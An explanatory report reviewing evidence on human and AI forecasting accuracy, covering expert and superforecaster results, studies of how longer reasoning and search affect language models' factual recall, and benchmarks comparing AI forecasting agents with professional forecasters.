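Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that they were generally better at interpreting evidence. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

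One result does suggest poor use of the available facts. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that continued the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. Both used only facts that people could have had in 2022, so missing information can't explain why people did no better. However, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited the algorithms.

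Forecasts from 2025 show more clearly where the mistakes came from. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

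Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he also fell short. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes:

- AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. This was partly a shortage of information, and waiting supplied it.
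- He hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress on a logarithmic scale implies. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same pace takes it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He could have corrected this without any new facts.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He doesn't estimate how much each correction contributed.

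Other people made better forecasts with even less information. In a survey from around the start of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd's August forecast was lower, even though it was for a date a year later. The available facts evidently allowed a better forecast than his, which he describes as rushed. The survey's forecasters still underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 percentage points.

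Others expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI advancing from human-level programming to superintelligence within a year. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. People with much the same public evidence therefore erred in both directions.

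These results suggest that the AI forecasts missed for two reasons. Forecasters couldn't know that the faster trend would continue, and many also made avoidable mistakes in extending the trends they could see. The scores can't show how much each problem mattered, partly because the questions weren't independent. A single surprise, such as faster progress in training AI models, could have made many forecasts wrong at once.

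The short-term questions help even less in judging which side was right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and how skeptical or concerned they were about long-term risk.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, and nobody had to change their mind. As in the casino contest, people's errors partly cancelled out. But the median didn't reliably beat the algorithm that continued the current trend, and it couldn't correct the mistake most participants shared of expecting too little from AI.

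## Can a language model reason its way to a fact it lacks?

Experimenters struggle to keep human forecasters away from the news and to measure how long they think, but both are easier with a language model. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the weights stay fixed while the model answers a question. If the model also has no internet access, it can use extra computation only to reason with the information it already has.

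Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Many models have a token budget or a reasoning-effort setting, such as low, medium or high. With open models, researchers can also force longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a single chain has no other attempt to use, so it must detect an early misunderstanding within that chain.

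A model can also answer the same question many times and choose one answer by majority vote or with a checker, such as a program that tests code. Some methods score unfinished attempts, abandon the weak ones and extend the rest. Hariri and colleagues warn that more attempts can make the final choice worse when the checker is imperfect, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a wrong one that passes the check.

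Tools are another use of computation. A calculator only helps a model deliberate, but a search engine brings in evidence the model didn't have, so tests with and without search measure different things.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and the model has a reliable way to judge them. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, where a model can check a step or run the code. But a model asked who won an award in 2010 can check its answer only against what it learned in training.

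### Mathematics and trivia in the same models

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the same models on competition mathematics (MATH) and two sets of factual questions, with no outside sources. The table shows the models' scores without and with reasoning.

| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% → 80.9% | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% |
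| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6% → 85.8% | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5% → 64.9% | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% |

Reasoning removed about three-quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's errors in mathematics, but only 27% of its errors on TriviaQA and 8% on Natural Questions. Olmo's errors fell by 50%, 23% and 6%, respectively. The smallest model barely improved on any of the tests.

Those figures compare some reasoning with none. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared smaller and larger amounts of reasoning, using eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The accuracy of the best method rose steadily with the computing budget. This is partly by construction, since a larger budget still allows the methods that use less computation, but some models clearly did better when they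 reasoned at length. On the harder half of the problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long attempts and 22% of its short ones. DeepSeek-R1 did worse in its long attempts, at 48% compared with 61% in its short ones.

### Fourteen models without a search engine

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models three sets of factual questions and varied how long each model reasoned. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, FACTS Parametric contains questions that resemble search engine queries, and FRAMES contains questions that require combining facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure.

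For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its scores on all three tests barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3–5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

False answers often became more common with extra thinking time. On SimpleQA, their rate rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, Grok-3 mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

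On SimpleQA, GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. The F-score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right, so it can stay flat while both shares change. GPT-5's false answers rose by 9 percentage points, so its correct answers must have risen by about 3 points to keep the F-score level.

Google's Gemini 2.5 models were a partial exception. Their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points as their thinking budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but doubling the budget again brought no further gain. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest budgets had cut the models off before they finished reasoning. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the size of a bail bond in a 2006 Florida case, it gave no answer with 256 tokens, but with 512 it finished its reasoning and gave a confident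 wrong answer.

The paper's title understates how useful reasoning was in the full results, because the main tests began with models that were already reasoning. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. At low effort, with an average of 477 tokens, it answered 41.4% correctly. The share of its attempted answers that were right also rose, from 45% to 74%, so the gain didn't come just from attempting more questions. Several thousand more tokens added little to its accuracy.

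### Why longer reasoning can produce more false answers

Zhao and colleagues found that models give more false answers after longer reasoning mostly because they answer questions they would otherwise have declined, rather than because they are wrong more often when they answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined.

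The same explanation covers most of the improvements. When higher effort removed one of Grok-3 mini's false answers on SimpleQA, 93% of the time the model had switched to "I don't know" instead of finding the right answer. Longer reasoning therefore changed these models' willingness to answer much more than it changed what they could recall.

The researchers also saw signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. In one example, the model first suggested that someone had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. People in the psychology experiments also became more confident without becoming more accurate, although, unlike the model, they had new material to read.

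Another piece of evidence for this bias is weaker. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the model probably wrote more text than at low effort before it first mentioned the wrong answer.

When Zhao and colleagues took a vote among 15 attempts, all five models tested this way gave fewer false answers, mostly because the models declined to answer more often. Voting rarely improved accuracy, and for o3-mini, 15 times as much computation left it unchanged. A vote can discard a wrong answer that a model gives only occasionally, much as averaging removed noise from the casino guesses, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from every attempt.

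### Missing facts and half-remembered ones

A model can derive a theorem from axioms, but it can't derive a stranger's birthday from arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues make this precise with the data processing inequality. Without outside sources, a model can't add information about the answer that the question and weights lack, however much it writes. If a question has m equally likely answers and the weights contain an amount of information I about which is right, the chance of error is at least:

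1 − (I + log 2)/log m

If the training data neither state nor imply a person's birthday, they provide no information about it, so I is zero, and there are 365 possible answers, so m is 365. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, because the model can only guess.

The theorem doesn't show how much of the information in its weights a model can use. Like the encrypted message, a stored fact may be inaccessible until the model does more computation.

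In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the passage leading up to the fact and having it supply the missing detail without reasoning. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the original order, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. A model passed only if it usually answered all four correctly.

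Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they otherwise missed, compared with 5–20% of the facts that they didn't seem to have stored. The models may have inferred or guessed some of the facts in that 5–20%, or they may have stored them without the storage test detecting it.

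These results probably overstate how well the strongest models remember more obscure facts, since Wikipedia is a likely source of training data. Less capable models have fewer facts to recover through reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 3.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly without reasoning and 3.3% with it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two ways in which reasoning helps a model remember. One is by giving it extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to match the reasoning's length, and its accuracy on a version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Repeating the sentence only once helped less. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, which fits the flat results at high effort.

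Reasoning can also help by bringing up related facts that prompt the missing one. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got it right when the researchers gave it the related facts from that list without the answer. Meaningless text of similar length didn't lead it to the right answer.

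This method depends on the intermediate facts being true. On the same SimpleQA questions, chains of reasoning with only correct facts led to the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for chains with at least one false fact. Harder questions produce more false facts, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question. Keeping only the chains with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers used a web search to identify those chains, so the model couldn't have selected the same ones by reasoning alone.

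A model can sometimes recognize an answer that it can't produce, much as a person can recognize a name in a list without being able to recall it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reversed questions were harder when models had to supply the answer themselves, but generally no harder when the right answer was among several choices.

Models can also derive answers from stored facts. Answering the Pink Floyd question requires two facts, that Picasso died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year. On FRAMES, which contains many such questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% with almost no reasoning to 64.9% at low effort. With almost no reasoning, it had declined to answer 75% of the questions, so part of the gain came from answering more of them.

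Better training can improve recall too, but it has similar limits. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, and its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on SimpleQA went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Even when a model has every fact it needs, longer reasoning can lead it away from the right answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, a prompt says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned longer. The researchers think models try to use everything in the prompt, including the distractions.

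Models also applied complicated methods to easy questions that looked familiar. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Some models treated this as the famous birthday problem and started calculating, although the answer is one.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it new evidence, in the form of 8 or 16 other students with their grades, largely corrected the problem.

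The results for logic puzzles are harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues had each model answer the same puzzle five times and found that its longer attempts were less accurate, with more second-guessing in the longest ones. But a model may write more because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, which is a better test, the results for these puzzles were mixed. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 appeared under both methods.

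Longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on several of the new tasks. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

Later work found similar problems on a wider range of tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to 11 existing tests. Misleading text written to resemble the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When distractions were present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

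The broad pattern from 2025 held in the 2026 studies, except that reasoning helped recall more than the first results suggested. There is less evidence on newer models. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with and without reasoning, but didn't compare several levels of effort. Developers have since released stronger models, which may stop reasoning sooner or recall more of what they have stored.

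### What a search engine adds

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) directly compared longer reasoning with access to sources. They took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which experts label their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to guess the hidden labels. "Calibration" here means agreement with the experts' labels, not with how often the statements prove true.

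Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at 24,576. The early gain was only ten statements and could be chance, but the later fall was nearly three times as large. The model also became more overconfident as its budget grew from zero to 384 tokens. In a second test, on how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer, reasoning reduced accuracy from the start.

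Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it had a search engine. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may matter more than depth of reasoning. But the IPCC prints its labels next to the statements in its online reports, so the search engine may often have given the model the answer. The result shows the value of looking up a known answer, but is weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody has published.

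Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, with and without a search tool, on 200 questions that require piecing together several obscure clues. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens didn't change the model's accuracy and raised its rate of false answers by more than 10 percentage points. With the tool, extra computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%, since the model could use that computation to find new evidence and work out what it implied.

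## Do AI forecasters gain more from thinking or from searching?

GPT-5 mini used its search tool to find published answers. A forecasting question has no published answer yet, so an AI forecaster can only find evidence and use it to judge how likely the event is. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much each step adds to accuracy.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Pastcasting tests a model on questions whose outcomes the researchers already know, but lets the model read only documents from before a chosen date. The researchers don't have to wait for results, and they can ask the same question again with a different model, more reasoning or fewer documents. They can't repeat a test on future events, because the news has changed by the next day.

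This works only if the model can't find out what happened, so its training data must end before the events in question. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 questions from October 2025. Its training data ran to January 2026, so it could know about later events, and it seemed to use that knowledge.

Search engines can also leak outcomes. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for pages dated 30 January 2026 or earlier. The search returned a page dated 9 January that named the medalists in an Olympic ski race held in February. Somebody had presumably updated the page after the race.

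Both groups therefore let models read only stored copies of pages. FutureSearch, the company where Liptay and colleagues work, sends each query to a live search engine and removes every result it hasn't stored. The remaining results keep the live engine's order, which could give models clues about what later turned out to matter.

### AI forecasters and the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's running test of AI forecasts. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, looks up recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

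The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in that summer's tournament, a difference that could easily be chance. A lead of that size means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% higher, such as 70.2% instead of 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points,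 which is like giving the actual outcome 70% instead of 57%. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026.

Other observers broadly agree. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now considers the two close. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He considers it an open question whether AI can also make good conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

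Parity with superforecasters is less impressive on questions where forecasters can see a market price. A pseudonymous critic calculates that none of the 527 forecasters entered in ForecastBench by August 2026 clearly beat the prices they saw, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Both may have done well partly by staying near a price that already reflected most of the available evidence.

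In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave the human professionals three days per question and let them discuss it, while bots had to answer within the last 90 minutes. This difference doesn't show what either side would have gained from more time, because that requires comparing the same forecaster under different conditions.

### Three months of news, replayed

Goel and colleagues made such comparisons with FutureSim, which replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. AI agents (models that can use tools repeatedly without supervision) forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. They can search an archive of more than seven million articles, but only those dated up to the current simulated day, and can revise their forecasts every day.

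The questions are open-ended, so guesses are rarely right. An agent can divide its probability among up to five answers, and accuracy is the share of questions on which its most probable answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 was the most accurate of five models. Goel and colleagues then tested it at its highest reasoning setting under four conditions:

| What GPT 5.5 could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
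| Search freely, with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Search freely, with new articles every day | 24.8% |
| Answer each question afresh one day before its outcome, searching freely | 31.2% |
| Answer each question one day before its outcome, after a single search | about half of 31.2% |

Fresh news raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. This report counts that as a gain from waiting, though the agent still had to search for the relevant articles. The gain was probably larger because Goel and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025, and others whose answers had become clear before January 2026. Old news would have been more useful if those questions had been kept.

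Searching thoroughly seems to have mattered at least as much as having the latest news. With one search of the latest news, GPT 5.5 answered roughly 16% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than when it searched freely through news that was up to three months old. Free searching also involves a lot of reasoning, because the agent reads one set of results before deciding what to look for next, so the doubling in accuracy comes from searching and reasoning together.

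The agent that followed the news every day was 6.4 points less accurate than the one that answered from scratch, even though it could read almost everything the other could. Missing evidence therefore can't explain much of the difference. The first agent had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions, and it may have revised its existing forecasts too little.

Another test supports the second explanation. Goel and colleagues started several models with the weakest model's poor forecasts. The models saw that these forecasts were scoring worse than making no forecast at all, but none improved them enough by the end to match the no-forecast score. Some of the models had done much better when they started with their own forecasts.

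GPT 5.5's top answer was correct more often when it answered afresh than when it updated its forecast daily. However, its score on FutureSim's version of the Brier score did not improve significantly, because it divided its probability poorly among the possible answers. On this measure, a certain and correct answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and a certain and wrong answer scores −1.

The condition without new articles is close to a test of repeated deliberation. GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts, but the revisions mainly made it more confident, and its average score ended below zero, worse than if it had made no forecasts. Tetlock's experts also became too confident when they worked through scenarios without new facts. Goel and colleagues noticed that several models treated their own earlier notes as established truths, which may be one reason for the overconfidence.

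### More reasoning about the same news

Goel and colleagues also ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Its accuracy and probabilities improved up to the "high" setting, but did not improve further at the top setting. Turning reasoning off worsened the probabilities much more than the accuracy, so some reasoning seems especially useful for deciding how confident to be.

GPT 5.5 also used its tools much more often at high effort, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from thinking and how much from the extra searches.

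Metaculus's own bots allow a better comparison. Each receives a summary of the news, answers the same prompt five times and submits a combined forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better for all eight. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version, on a scale where zero is the average bot's score. If reasoning made no difference, this result would happen by chance about once in 256 tries, although the pairs weren't fully independent because they answered the same questions.

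Most of the improvement probably came from thinking, since the two versions of each model appear to have received much the same news. Each model was tested at only two settings, so the results can't show where the gains would stop.

Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research methods, and none clearly did best. The confidence interval for the bot that used Metaculus's usual news service even overlapped with the interval for the bot that did no research. But the intervals were wide, so research could still have helped considerably, and a newer model might make better use of it.

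More reasoning doesn't always improve research either. In a separate FutureSearch test, agents answer difficult questions from stored web pages. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.514 at low effort to 0.553 at high effort, while GPT-5's fell from 0.496 to 0.481.

### Whose research, and whose judgment?

FutureSearch sells forecasting agents that do their own research, so it benefits commercially if people believe that research matters most. It also publishes some of the most detailed evidence on the question, including results that suggest otherwise.

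Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) is a pastcasting test with 1,417 yes-or-no questions about late 2025 and an average of about 10,000 stored web pages per question. Four models forecast the answers under two conditions, with similarly simple instructions. In one, each model did its own research, typically making 10–20 tool calls in five or six minutes. In the other, all four received the same research summaries from an earlier system and couldn't search further. The table gives their Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale.

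| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For comparison, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" answers would score about 0.20. Grok's score with its own research covers only 1,300 questions because of technical failures.

Liptay and colleagues conclude that Opus found information in its own research that the summaries lacked. Without that research, its score was 0.022 worse and it fell behind Gemini. The other three models did about as well with the summaries as with their own research. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better evidence, but the results don't show that agents in general need to do their own research.

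With the summaries, those three models' forecasts became better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, which shows that the summaries gave them more useful information than they had found themselves. But their calibration got worse, which canceled most or all of the benefit. For GPT-5.4, the gain from better separation was 0.011 and the loss from worse calibration was 0.016. Liptay and colleagues couldn't explain the worse calibration. The result resembles the experiments in which people became overconfident after receiving more material.

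Other results from BTF-2 show that judgment matters even when the evidence is identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 3.0 Pro, received the same summaries and more detailed instructions that included forecasting advice. The newer model scored 0.129, better than the older model's 0.138. The improvement could only have come from better reasoning or background knowledge.

More detailed instructions also helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.141 with the simple instructions to 0.129 with the detailed ones, without any new evidence. That is more than half of what Opus gained by doing its own research. With the detailed instructions, Gemini matched Opus, even though Gemini used somebody else's summaries and Opus used its own. The detailed instructions didn't improve Opus's score when it did its own research, so its judgment may have had less room to improve.

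Averaging also helped. On the 1,367 questions that all the compared agents completed, the mean of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for Opus, the best of the four. Because each agent had done its own research, averaging combined their evidence as well as canceling some of their errors, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the value of judgment than it appears. FutureSearch's own system reached 0.119 by combining several runs and correcting for known biases, at about three times the cost of one Opus forecast.

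Adding forecasters helps only if they are good enough. In Metaculus's summer tournament, Wilson found that the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

### What the worst forecasts had in common

Liptay and colleagues had experienced human forecasters examine 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, including many that were much worse than those of the company's own system. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24 and judged most of the rest to be of high quality. This suggests that poor reasoning did not cause most of the bad forecasts, since experts should usually be able to find such errors.

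Most of these misses may therefore have come from missing evidence or from events that really were unlikely. But the researchers left out mistakes that Opus didn't repeat when they ran it again. The experts may also have overlooked evidence that better research would have found.

One of the 24 concerned a possible week-long national strike by Nigerian university staff. The union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president had said there would be no going back. At the same press conference, the president had also said that the union would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. Opus put the probability of a strike at 72%. FutureSearch's system put it at 30%, partly because negotiations had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended its warning strike, and no qualifying strike followed. Opus had evidence of the president's position but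 mistook a bargaining threat for a firm commitment.

Repeating a forecast often won't correct such a mistake. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on 200 questions that had been difficult for an earlier model. On 45% of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers can't tell whether the stored pages lacked the crucial information, the question was too hard for the model, or the forecast was sensible and something unlikely happened.

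### A library of other agents' discoveries

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* makes the stronger claim that the bottleneck on its next test, BTF-3, is "search, not reasoning". BTF-3 uses newer models and questions from April and May 2026.

To test this, the company extracted 52,000 facts about the world from the explanations that agents had written for 4,517 forecasts, leaving out the agents' reasoning and probabilities. A typical fact was that the International Monetary Fund's calendar listed no meeting on Lebanon before July. The company then showed agents their original forecasts with relevant facts from other agents' research, and asked them to update the forecasts. Agents saw only facts that had been available by the date of the original forecast.

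Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved by 0.0022 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.0166. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more each time the library grew and did better than in a control test without the extra information, so reconsidering the forecast can't alone explain its improvement. Opus 5 gained much less, probably because it had already found most of the important facts.

A direct comparison of the two models' research supports that explanation. An AI judge picked out facts that each almost settled a question. Of these facts, 23.7% appeared only in Opus 5's research and 7.5% only in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison covered only 32 questions, so both figures are rough.

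The library of earlier searches helps because some facts are hard to find. If each research attempt has a 5% chance of turning up a certain fact, an agent needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of finding it. But an agent with access to dozens of earlier searches will probably see it straight away.

FutureSearch also studied why the same agent gives different forecasts when it answers a question twice. When the agent repeated only the final judgment, using the same research, the variance in its forecasts was 22–29% of the variance between complete runs. The company attributes the rest to differences in what the agent found.

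Variance between runs measures only the errors that change from one run to the next, so that result is weaker evidence about the total error than it seems. An agent that always takes political threats too literally would make the same mistake in every run, which would add nothing to the variance. A crucial fact that every run missed would also add nothing. Search could cause three-quarters of the disagreement between runs while poor judgment caused most of the error they share.

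FutureSearch also reports that leading models give similarly well-calibrated forecasts when they receive the same findings. That may be true of its newest models, but it wasn't true of the models in BTF-2, whose scores on the same summaries ranged from 0.141 to 0.163. The library experiment is better evidence, because the company changed the information and measured the effect on accuracy. It shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was missing useful facts that other agents had found, but it doesn't show how much the model would have gained from better judgment.

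### Where to spend the computation

Forecasters can also save effort by concentrating it on selected questions. *Allocation, Not Volume* (Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML) compared three ways of using computation on 228 yes-or-no questions. The answer to half of them was "yes", so random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for the small model GPT-5.4 mini.

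| How the system spends computation | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a cheap forecast, then spends more if it is uncertain | 80.7% | $0.18 |
| Combines several agents on every question | 78.1% | $0.90 |
| Has a critic challenge the forecaster on every question | 76.8% | $1.67 |

The most expensive method was the least accurate, but it got only nine fewer questions right than the cheapest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost is much clearer, and the selective method was also cheaper with several other models.

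The selective method has a weakness that may not show in the averages. If the low-compute forecast is confident and wrong, the system won't use more computation on it, just as the person who misread the voting rule in the parliamentary example sees no reason to read the newspapers again. The system may also waste computation on questions that are uncertain only because nobody can yet know the answer. Still, the reduction in computation suggests that the low-compute forecast's uncertainty was a useful guide on these questions.

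*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) addresses a similar question about choosing a method, but its forecasting programs use fixed formulas instead of language models. One estimates probabilities from how often similar changes happened in the past. Another imitates a system in which five agents examine different evidence and a supervisor combines their forecasts.

Which program did better depended on where the questions came from. On armed-conflict data, the program that used past frequencies scored 0.111 and the one that imitated five agents scored 0.154 (lower is better). On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which already have a market price, the five-agent program did slightly better, at 0.017 compared with 0.021.

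Wang then built a rule that chooses a program for each question and adjusts as results come in. Across 16 sets of questions, it averaged 0.1839, almost the same as the 0.1841 for the program based on past frequencies. On one of those sets, choosing the best program for every question would have scored 0.120, but that would have required knowing the outcomes. Wang's results support checking past frequencies before building anything elaborate. They can't show when a language model should reason for longer, because no language model reasoned in the tests.

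### When more capable models forecast worse

Better reasoning usually makes forecasts more accurate, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports an exception when something grows explosively and may suddenly stop, such as an epidemic.

In one experiment, models received the first 60 days of simulated epidemics as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every simulation, a public-health measure later slowed the spread. Across 27 models, the correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, so the more capable models tended to forecast worse. When the numbers grew in a straight line before falling, the correlation was +0.61.

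The models had to give a range of possible values, which the researchers scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, and y is the actual outcome, the score is:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z, and a lower total is better.

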